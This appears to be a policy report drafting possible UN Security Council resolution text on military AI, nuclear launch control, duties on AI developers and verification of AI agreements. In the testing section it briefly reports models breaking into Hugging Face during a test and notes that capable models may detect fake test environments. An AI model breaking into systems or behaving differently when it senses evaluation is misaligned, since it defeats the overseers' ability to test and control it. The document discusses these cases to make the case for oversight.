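States also disagree about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on including it in 2025, while most states feared that it would exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property. The chair interpreted it as covering any system with the relevant capability, so the word may now matter less than it appears to.

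The December draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, therefore removed the paragraph and left it for possible future negotiations, according to the UN's transcript of the debate. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

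The ICRC (2026) also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A bridge can be a lawful target while troops are using it and a civilian object an hour later, and a weapon already in flight may not detect the change. This limit would restrict any army that plans to use autonomous weapons against supply routes. The proposed ban on targeting people would be a bigger restriction because it would rule out systems designed to find and kill infantry.

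It is hard to tell how many armies such rules would affect today. Pakistan's defence minister told the Council in 2025 that the conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). But public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews points out.

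### Investigation and accountability

Since 2019 the parties in Geneva have agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions on weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Guterres similarly warned the Council in November 2026 against AI becoming a "convenient alibi", Xinhua reported.

The principle does not identify the responsible person. Suppose an autonomous drone hits an ambulance. The operator followed the manual, the commander relied on a successful test, and the programmer did not foresee that the army would use it in fog. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces did, but a court might be unable to convict any of the three. In March 2026, In den Bosch described a dispute in Geneva over whether such accountability gaps exist, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Some states think new rules are needed to close them, while others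 reply that humanitarian law already places its obligations on states and individuals.

An army can make responsibility for an autonomous system clearer by naming, before each mission, the officer who answers for it. It should also record what the sensors detected, what the software recommended, who approved the recommendation and which software version was running. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell a software fault from a reckless order. Contracts with suppliers would have to guarantee access to the data, which some companies regard as a trade secret.

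The experts' drafts required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. Russia objected that the word "must" amounted to dictating how states run their domestic affairs. Pakistan did not find the paragraph intrusive, because it let each state choose its own procedure and states already had a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The chair first clarified that the paragraph covered only a state's own use of these weapons, and later cut it down further.

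A Council resolution could call upon states to preserve an AI system's records for a fixed period after any credible report of unlawful harm, and to publish whether they opened an investigation and what it concluded. Neither measure would interfere in any trial. Publication would matter most to the victims' families, who otherwise may never learn that software was involved.

### Whether the Council should leave this to Geneva

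A Council resolution could address more states than the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 65 fewer parties than the UN has members. It could also cover nuclear command and software that only recommends targets, both of which the mandate of the convention's expert group excludes. It could do so sooner, since the experts have until late 2028 to finish and any party can block the result. Even a non-binding resolution would put China, Russia and the United States on record as supporting the same text, which the last REAIM summit failed to do.

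The opposing argument is that the Council would undercut the talks. Russia told the parties in September that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive", and Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to the work. Russia may prefer a forum where it can block decisions, but it also has a veto in the Council. The objection also has more merit than its supporters' motives suggest.

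The Security Council's 15 members would have a few weeks to agree on wording that took the Geneva experts 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They would probably choose the weakest version, and opponents of a treaty could then present it as the most the world can accept. Campaigners for a treaty would also be worse off, because most of the states that support negotiations have no seat on the Council. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the Geneva text before the experts had finished it, and the ICRC noted that 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations in October.

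Supporters of a Council text can reply that the two forums need not address the same subjects. The Council could welcome the Geneva elements without rewriting them, urge the parties to finish by November 2028, and state that nothing in its resolution limits what they may agree. It could then focus on subjects outside the Geneva mandate.

This reply works for nuclear decisions and for AI that recommends targets. It is less convincing for limits on autonomous weapons, where even a careful reference to "control and human judgment" would invite members to renegotiate the wording. A drafter should limit the paragraph on autonomous weapons to the deadline and the disclaimer. Anything more ambitious would also face the American objection to global governance of AI.

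### Nuclear decisions, from statement to operative paragraph

Human control over nuclear use is the best candidate for a rule written by the Council. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and four of them have already endorsed such control. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, a pledge Chile later echoed. The first version of the Political Declaration repeated this language, but the revised version dropped it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable joint pledge.

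In its December 2025 resolution, the General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of command systems that contain AI, and to confirm this in published policies. Several nuclear powers voted against the resolution. The expert commission that advised REAIM also recommended barring AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to CIGI.

Take Guterres's formula from November 2026, that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone". As a political statement it is clear enough, but it names no state and sets no task. A first attempt at an operative paragraph might read:

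> *Calls upon* nuclear-weapon States to maintain human control over nuclear weapons.

"Nuclear-weapon States" is a term from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and covers only the five permanent members. "Each State that possesses nuclear weapons" would add India, North Korea and Pakistan. It would also let the Council cover Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them, without naming it.

The term "human control" is ambiguous here, as it is in Geneva. It could mean that a president makes the decision, or that people supervise every computer in the chain. The drafter should name the act that AI must not perform. A ban on AI "executing" a decision could cover the software that guides a missile after launch, and a ban on "transmitting" an order could affect ordinary communications equipment. A ban on issuing or altering an order would more closely address what governments fear.

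The paragraph also needs a deadline and something that outsiders can read. A fuller version would be:

A resolution could call on each State that possesses nuclear weapons to ensure that only a human being can decide to use them, and that no AI system can issue or alter a launch order. It could also call on each of these States to send the Secretary-General, by 30 September 2027, a statement for publication identifying the national law, policy or order that puts this into effect, and to report any change within 30 days. It could ask the Secretary-General to publish each statement within 14 days of receiving it. The resolution could affirm that these measures do not require any State to disclose its command procedures, do not imply acceptance of nuclear weapons, and do not affect any obligation to disarm.

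Paragraph 9 does not ask for a list of states that failed to reply, because the Secretary-General would then have to decide whether Israel belonged on it. Paragraph 10 is partly meant for the many governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons and would not vote for a text that seemed to approve of using them carefully. Outsiders could check that a state had published a rule, but they could hardly tell whether its command system complied with it.

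These paragraphs would require little of most nuclear forces beyond a written statement. A state with a system that launches automatically after its leaders are dead would have to put a person back into the launch decision. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system built for use if the leadership had been killed. By most accounts it leaves the final step to duty officers, but nobody outside Russia can be certain.

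The paragraphs leave out the most difficult part of the 2022 pledge, the word "informing". In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. If an AI system had combined the data and sent the leadership a confident warning, a human would still have made the decision, but based on false information.

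The resolution could also require trained staff to check any AI-generated warning against an independent source before it reaches the person who can order a launch. This would improve safety more than paragraph 7 would, but it would take up some of the few minutes a leader has during a real attack and bring the Council much closer to procedures that nuclear powers keep secret. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could accept the principle without going beyond what they promised in 2022, while China and Russia would have to make a new commitment.

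## Duties on states to control private developers and users

A government can order its own armed forces to follow a rule on military AI, but most frontier models belong to companies, which the Council may not be able to bind directly. The Council has dealt with this problem before by ordering every state to control the people and businesses on its territory, in 2001 to fight terrorism and in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. An AI resolution could borrow wording from both, and the 2004 resolution already covers much of the ban that Amodei asked the Council to support.

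### Resolution 1373 on terrorism

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) requires every state to make it a crime to fund terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people who commit them, deny those people safe haven, and help prevent attacks, including by warning other states. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Until then, the Council had mostly used Chapter VII against a particular country or group, but Resolution 1373 applies to terrorism anywhere and has no end date. Many parliaments had to change their criminal law to comply.

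The resolution does not define terrorism. This made it easier to adopt quickly, but some governments then passed terrorism laws broad enough to use against peaceful opponents. An order to criminalise "malicious use of AI" would carry the same risk.

A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors compliance. States had 90 days to send it a first report, and all of them eventually did. The committee's staff also visit countries to see how the laws work in practice. They visited seven in 2025, including Norway and Somalia, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). At that rate, visiting every UN member once would take more than 27 years.

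### Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bind states, but in early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network. President George W. Bush had already asked the Council for a resolution on the problem. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says the American draft circulated among the permanent members for months before the elected members saw it. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the draft became a narrower code of conduct during those months, one that all five permanent members could accept. Russia joined the sponsors, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004.

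The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) contains three main orders:

- States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, developing, transferring or using these weapons, and from helping or financing anyone who does.
- They must control "related materials", which include equipment and technology, by keeping account of them, protecting them physically, policing borders and regulating exports.

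Each state chooses how to carry out these orders. It must have "appropriate effective" laws, but the Council did not define either word. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Council only "calls upon" states to draw up lists of controlled items, cooperate against trafficking and inform industry of its obligations. An AI resolution could combine orders and requests in the same way.

### How well states have carried out resolution 1540

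First reports under Resolution 1540 were due six months after its adoption. In March 2023, the chair of the 1540 committee told the Council that 185 states had reported. The other eight were more than 18 years late. Only 38 states had ever submitted a voluntary plan for implementing the resolution.

A state can report without having passed the required laws. The committee's experts compare each country's legislation with the resolution's requirements and record the results in a matrix. By most accounts many gaps remain, especially on biological materials, for which there is no international inspectorate. The committee cannot fine states, and it can inspect a laboratory only if invited. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive governments could get it implemented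 worldwide, which is still the main difficulty two decades later.

The committee has lasted well beyond its original two-year term. The Council has renewed it several times, including for ten years in 2011. The pandemic then delayed a major review, according to Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022), so the Council gave the committee short extensions. Resolution 2663 of November 2022 extended its mandate to 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations (2022). The committee must brief the Council every year and carry out a full review after five years, as Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) explains.

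### A ban on AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction

According to Xinhua, Amodei presented a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support. A criminal-law version that also covers chemical and nuclear weapons might read:

> 11. *Decides* that all States shall, within 24 months, make it a serious criminal offence for a non-State actor knowingly to use an AI system to develop, produce or acquire a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or knowingly to supply an AI system for that purpose, except in authorised research on protection against such weapons;

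Most of these duties are already law. Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by any means, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop biological weapons. Someone who designs a pathogen with a chatbot therefore commits the same crime as someone who does so with a textbook. Paragraph 11 of the proposed resolution would explicitly make it an offence to supply the AI system, and would set a deadline for states with incomplete laws to complete them.

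The word "knowingly" protects a company whose safeguards fail despite its efforts. It would also protect a careless company, so a separate paragraph needs to require testing. Safety testers ask models for help with weapons to find out whether the models will give it. Without the exception for research, a tester could commit the offence by doing the work that the next paragraph requires.

A ban that also applied to governments would be easy to draft for biological weapons, because the Council could cite the Biological Weapons Convention. The permanent members would veto such a ban for nuclear weapons, because they have nuclear arsenals and will not give up using AI to design or service them.

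Enforcement would depend heavily on developers, who can see what people ask a model that runs on company servers. The police would be unlikely to notice someone using a downloaded model at home. There is little public evidence that terrorists are using AI to develop such weapons. When Alexandre Zouev, the acting UN counter-terrorism chief, briefed the Council in February 2026, the uses of AI he described were radicalisation and recruitment.

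### Testing before release

The proposal for an international institution that twenty countries made in September came with a demand for mandatory testing. In all, 22 leaders endorsed the statement, and they also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to judge a model's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. An operative paragraph could turn their demand into specific duties:

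> 12. *Calls upon* each State in which a developer of frontier models operates to require the developer, by 31 December 2027, to:
>
> (a) test each new frontier model for its ability to help make the weapons named in paragraph 11, to break into computer systems and to escape human control;
>
> (b) keep the model isolated from outside networks until those tests are complete;
>
> (c) give the results to a national authority at least 30 days before release, and obey any order from that authority to delay or stop the release;

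Sub-paragraph (b) is included because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a duty that began only at release would have come too late. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries called for new models to start out isolated from external networks and under independent supervision, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian report. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign, saying the recent incidents mainly reflected engineering mistakes, not an existential danger. Even if LeCun is right, the case for isolation is still good, since engineering rules are meant to prevent such mistakes.

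Tests on a closed network are less realistic. An AI agent that normally searches the web may behave differently there, and a developer could miss a problem that only appears online. Developers can build imitation websites for their tests, but a capable model may detect that they are fake.

The 30 days come from a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Hassabis proposed an American standards body, funded by the AI companies, that would review models for up to 30 days before release. The review would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory once the method was shown to work. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates American aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

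Sub-paragraph (c) is closer to Amodei's version. A state could leave the testing to an industry body, but an official would need the power to act on a bad result. The American government has already shown it can stop a model. TechCentral reports that it shut down Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June. The United States might still refuse to let the Council tell it when to use that power.

The paragraph also needs a definition of "frontier model". The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is easy to check but can miss models that become dangerous in use. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognises that a model's effects also depend on the software around it and on the compute available when it runs. The Council could let each state set its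 own threshold and ask it to publish its reasons, but developers would then have some incentive to move to the state with the highest threshold.

### Securing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a thief could undo much of what testing achieved. Resolution 1540 already requires states to account for dangerous materials and secure them, and the same idea works for weights:

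> 13. *Calls upon* each State in which a developer of frontier models operates to require the developer to keep a record of every copy of the weights of its unpublished frontier models, to protect those copies against theft by outsiders and employees, and to have an independent body test that protection every year;

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers including the Chinese company Zhipu already promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Deciding how strong that protection must be is harder. In 2024, researchers at RAND described five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable intelligence services. The top level would be expensive and slow down a company's research, but anything less would leave the most valuable models vulnerable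 to the best-equipped thieves. A Council resolution could set protection against criminal groups as the minimum and leave any stricter requirements to states.

The intelligence services of some permanent members would probably like to steal a rival's model weights. These states can accept a duty to guard models at home while still trying to steal them abroad. Paragraph 13 also does not cover distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers without obtaining the weights.

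China would read paragraph 13 with export controls in mind. People's Daily's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in March 2026 that AI could be misused to spread weapons of mass destruction, but objected to the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation. The paragraph therefore covers theft and does not mention sales. The preamble could also borrow resolution 1540's assurance that preventing proliferation should not hamper cooperation for peaceful purposes.

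### Requiring companies to report incidents

A government cannot warn another state about an incident it has not heard of. The notices between states in paragraph 4 therefore depend on a duty that companies owe to their own governments:

> 14. *Calls upon* each State to require any company that develops or operates a frontier model on its territory to inform a national authority within 24 hours of discovering that the model has entered or disrupted a computer system without authorisation, or that someone has stolen its weights, and to protect employees who report such events;

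The European code allows companies two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Those periods are reasonable for a regulator that wants to learn from an accident, but too long for a foreign government that must decide whether it is under attack. In the hypothetical power cut described earlier, the most dangerous decision came after nine hours, so even a 24-hour deadline might be too late. A state could ask companies to telephone at once and send a written report the next day.

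Companies will worry that their reports could become evidence in court. If every report led to a prosecution, lawyers would advise their clients to investigate slowly. Aviation authorities often address this by treating honest mistakes leniently when they are reported promptly, and a state could do the same without excusing recklessness. Protecting employees who speak up covers cases where managers decide to say nothing.

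### Help for states that lack capacity

Few governments have staff who can test a frontier model, and some would struggle even to draft the offence in paragraph 11. Resolution 1540 "invites" states to offer assistance in response to specific requests. During the update of the resolution in 2016, members discussed a dedicated provision for building capacity but could not agree on one, according to King's College London's *UNSC adopts resolution 2325 (2016) after comprehensive review of UNSCR1540 (2004)*. An AI text could at least make sure that requests receive an answer:

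> 15. *Invites* States to send the Secretary-General specific requests for help with paragraphs 11 to 14, and *urges* each State in which a developer of frontier models operates to answer every such request within 90 days, with an offer of help or a reason for declining;

The most useful help would be a model law that a small justice ministry could adapt and a place for its officials in another country's testing institute. This is one of the few measures that might appeal to the United States, because it fits the US call in September for sharing best practices. It would also give governments without AI companies a reason to vote for the resolution. A rich state could still refuse every request for help, as long as it replied by the deadline.

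### What the Paris Call covers and leaves out

Some governments and companies have already promised to do part of this. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists them all, along with four non-governmental organisations. The text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the September Council meeting among the efforts it builds on.

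ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in detail, and the table compares them with the paragraphs above.

| Draft paragraph | What the signatories promised | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Weapons ban | Evaluations will look closely at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse | A criminal offence |
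| 12. Testing | A common evaluation framework, access for qualified independent experts, publication of non-sensitive results, and ways to shut models down | A duty to test before release, and an authority that can stop one |
| 13. Model security | Stronger internal oversight | Any specific protection for weights |
| 14. Company reports | Better early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers | A deadline and a named recipient |
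| 15. Help for other states | A public repository of evaluation results | Training or legal help |

The Paris Call is more ambitious than these paragraphs on liability. In it, policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A company that might have to pay for damage abroad has a financial reason to prevent it, even without inspections. But states would need years to agree on common liability rules, so a Council text could do little more than encourage that work.

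Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out that the Paris Call has no sanctions or compulsory deadlines and gives no international authority the power to order a suspension. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the Call's contents but said they would never work without regulators to follow them up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Countries that turned the promises into national law, as paragraphs 12 to 14 ask, would meet that criticism.

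Only two Council members, France and Bahrain, signed the international declaration on AI safety and security, which is discouraging for a Council vote. The British government and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither country signed. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. But Google and Meta accepted voluntary safety measures at the White House in September, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, Infostart reports. The two companies may therefore object more to an international text than to the measures themselves.

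### A new resolution, an amendment or a new reading of 1540

The Council could put these duties in a new resolution, add them to resolution 1540, or interpret it as already covering AI.

Reinterpreting Resolution 1540 would require the fewest changes. Its definition of related materials includes technology on "national control lists" that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state put the weights of certain AI models on its list, the existing text would arguably require it to secure them and control their export. But other states could leave weights off their lists, and any of the fifteen Council members, all of which sit on the 1540 Committee, could resist a common interpretation.

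The Council could settle part of the question itself in one sentence:

> *Affirms* that the prohibitions required by paragraph 2 of resolution 1540 (2004) apply to activities carried out with the help of AI systems;

This would achieve most of what paragraph 11 does without creating a new crime or requiring a new finding under Article 39. It would not set a deadline for states with incomplete laws, but resolution 1540 already requires those states to complete them.

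An amendment could go further, and the 1540 committee's current review would be a suitable occasion for one. The committee is due to complete the review and submit proposed revisions to its mandate by December 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*. Model security would fit well beside the existing duties on dangerous materials. Fu made his remarks about AI at a briefing on resolution 1540, which suggests China considers AI relevant to the committee's work.

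However, reopening resolution 1540 in 2027 could revive the disputes that hampered the last attempt to modernise it. In 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, told the Council that the resolution "needs to be adaptable" to easier and cheaper ways of making weapons, according to UN News' *As UN takes stock of landmark resolution on weapons proliferation*. King's College London judged that the update that followed contained little that was new. Members also could not agree on the separate convention on chemical and biological terrorism that Russia had wanted.

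Resolution 1540 concerns only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so neither reinterpreting it nor modestly amending it would cover an AI agent that breaks into a power grid. Incident reports and tests for loss of control need a new resolution. The most practical division is for the new resolution to affirm that resolution 1540 applies to AI and to cover testing and company reports, while model security is left to the 2027 review. If the review fails, paragraph 13 can also go into the new resolution.

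### The charge that the Council is legislating for the world

In April 2004, six days before the vote on resolution 1540, the Security Council held an open debate on the draft. India's ambassador acknowledged the danger of terrorists obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons but warned that legislating under Chapter VII could upset the Council's balance of power with the General Assembly.

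The legal argument is that states normally take on new obligations by consent, negotiating a treaty that each then decides whether to join. The Charter gives the Council power to deal with threats to the peace, so on this view its orders should concern a particular threat and end when the threat does. The legal scholar Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers for this reason. Another objection is unfairness, since the permanent members can veto any rule they would find inconvenient, while other states are bound by whatever rules the Council adopts.

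The Charter's wording supports the Council. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from one place or to end by a certain date, and Article 41 leaves the choice of measures open. The later conduct of states also supports the Council, since nearly all of them reported under both resolutions. In 2014 the Council legislated again, in resolution 2178, which ordered all states to criminalise travelling abroad for terrorism.

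Another, more practical reply is that the Council can act more quickly than states usually make treaties, as Chatham House noted. This matters when companies release new models every few months. But speed helps only if the Council chooses the right rule, and a mistake in a binding resolution can be hard to correct because any permanent member can veto its repeal.

Stefan Talmon, another legal scholar, took a middle position in 2005, accepting that the Council may legislate if its rules are necessary and proportionate and reflect the general will of states. Paragraph 11 would probably meet these conditions, because almost every state already regards the conduct as criminal. Binding duties to test and secure models might not meet them. Resolutions 1373, 1540 and 2178 all target terrorists or weapons traffickers, and none sets up a licensing system for the main products of a lawful industry.

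This is a good reason to use "calls upon" in paragraphs 12 to 14. The sponsors can reduce the objection further by showing a draft to states outside the Council before the permanent members have settled it, which did not happen in 2004. They could also have the paragraphs expire after five years unless renewed, but a single permanent member could then end them by vetoing the renewal.

### Openly published weights

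Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. After that, guarding the weights serves no purpose, and nobody can recall the copies. The shutdown mechanisms promised in the Paris Call face this problem too because, as Diario Huarpe notes, the signatories have not worked out how to stop a system that is running on many servers.

Testing before publication is therefore the only one of these measures that could still prevent harm. The testing has to be more demanding than for a closed model, because users can retrain a published model to remove its refusals. The developer's own staff should remove the refusals first and then test that version. Paragraph 12 should also define "release" to include publishing weights, so that a company cannot avoid the 30-day notice by giving the model away. Hassabis also wanted the same rules for open and closed models.

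A ban on publication would be simpler but would lose important votes. According to TechCentral, Zhipu founder Tang Jie argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, told the Council that the greatest danger is an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and the rest. A hospital that cannot afford the best closed model may depend on an open one to find flaws in its network. The argument for open access is persuasive for cybersecurity, where defenders can repair a flaw in hours, but much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute.

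Open models also affect which closed models are worth protecting. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But it also means that each new open release removes the duty to guard every less capable closed model.

### States that host no developers

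The duties in paragraphs 12 and 13 fall only on states in which a developer operates, because most UN members have no company that builds frontier models. If every member had to create a testing authority, many would pass laws that were never used, and the Council would receive more late reports.

These states still matter, because a criminal can use a model from anywhere and a data centre in one country can run a model from another. A developer could also move to avoid regulation, as shipowners do when they register vessels in countries with lax rules. Paragraphs 12 and 13 would start to apply when the developer arrived, but the new host might have no law or staff ready. A state could prepare cheaply by adopting a short law that recognises test results from a list of foreign authorities and prohibits the release of a frontier model without such results.

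### When a state's own developer is the danger

Resolution 1540 assumes that a state wants to stop the non-state actor. A government may not want to stop an AI company that earns export revenue and supplies its army, and it might accept weak test results or conceal an incident. A state laboratory could fall outside the system, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Paragraphs 12 to 14 avoid that gap by referring to developers and companies, and a drafter should add "whether publicly or privately owned".

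The United States, which hosts OpenAI and Anthropic, is the clearest case of a state that no resolution could force to supervise its companies. It could veto any attempt by the Council to punish it for failing to do so. In mid-September, President Trump rejected calls for more regulation and called the claim that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, according to Boursorama (2026).

Other states could still refuse to let an untested model into their markets, which would cost its developer money. They could also appeal to a rule that does not depend on the new resolution. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, over British warships that struck mines off Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. A Council resolution could recall that obligation and mention AI systems. A government that had received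 test results showing that a model could break into foreign networks would then find it harder to claim ignorance.

The affected state could also bring the dispute to the Council under Chapter VI. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires any party to a dispute, including a permanent member, to abstain from votes under that chapter. Members have rarely insisted on this in recent decades, and the Council can only make recommendations under Chapter VI. But if a model from an American company had shut down a French hospital, the United States would have to justify voting on a dispute to which it was a party.

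## Checking that states comply

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a commitment, and how difficult it is depends on what evidence the promised conduct leaves. Anyone can look up whether a government has published a nuclear policy or passed a law on AI testing. It is much harder to find out whether its air force lets software pick targets, because the evidence is on classified computers. Inspectors can read documents, count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but they can do very little about a file that can be carried on a pocket-sized drive.

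Most recent research therefore concentrates on computing at large scale, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They divide the problem into four checks:

- the state's chips really did the work it declared;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- the known data centres did nothing else on the side;
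- there are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so one poor check makes the whole scheme poor, even if the other three are excellent. Even a perfect scheme would show only that states had followed the rule as written, and a rule that limits training compute can miss dangerous models.

### Why military AI resists inspection

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

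No instrument exists for checking that states comply with limits on AI. Two drones may have the same airframe, camera and chip even though only one waits for an operator's approval before it attacks. The difference may be a single software setting, which a technician can change after the inspectors leave. The army can also keep a second version of the program elsewhere. Deleting a program, unlike destroying a missile, may therefore not eliminate it, because other copies may remain.

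It is just as hard to tell from the hardware what it is being used for. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computing. That is too pessimistic for broad categories of computing, since training a model and running one draw power in different patterns. But training a model to find tumours looks much like training one to find tanks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that some risky military uses may not be tied to any easily detected site.

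Arms control is so rare because states refuse inspections that would reveal more than whether they comply, as real inspections do, according to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman summarised in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). An inspector who reads a drone's targeting code to see whether a human must approve each attack will also learn which sensors the drone relies on, and so how to fool it. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that the problem is worst for technologies that, like AI, have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart and are widespread in both sectors.

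States can make narrow promises about particular weapons or sites, so *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes too far in concluding that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is impossible. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years. They expect the main barriers to be a lack of political will and the loss of secrecy.

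### Declarations with spot checks

A state could declare its large data centres, the chips in them and the work those chips did. Inspectors would then check a random sample. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. When 0.1 per cent are missing, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. These numbers are almost the same for a country with 100,000 chips as for one with 10 million.

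Inspecting a sample of the chips on a state's list cannot reveal chips that the state left off. The state could also move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, unless the inspectors arrive at short notice and read serial numbers.

Checking what the chips did is harder. Inspectors could choose random stretches of a declared training run, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might forge convincing records of a run that never happened, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries. Inspectors would also need access to the model and its training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Both sides could protect these secrets by jointly guarding a small group of computers that takes in large amounts of data but releases only a short answer, such as "complies" or "does not comply". States could start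 exchanging lists of data centres next year, but the guarded computers and the tests for forgery still need development.

Six American companies will soon gain experience with outside checks under voluntary measures they accepted at the White House in September. The measures include internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have since promised to hire the auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The September text does not specify what an auditor must test, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Another government would learn little from these audits unless it could see at least a summary.

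### Satellites and electricity records

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how the difficulty of hiding a data centre changes with its size, which they measure in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
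| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this test alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

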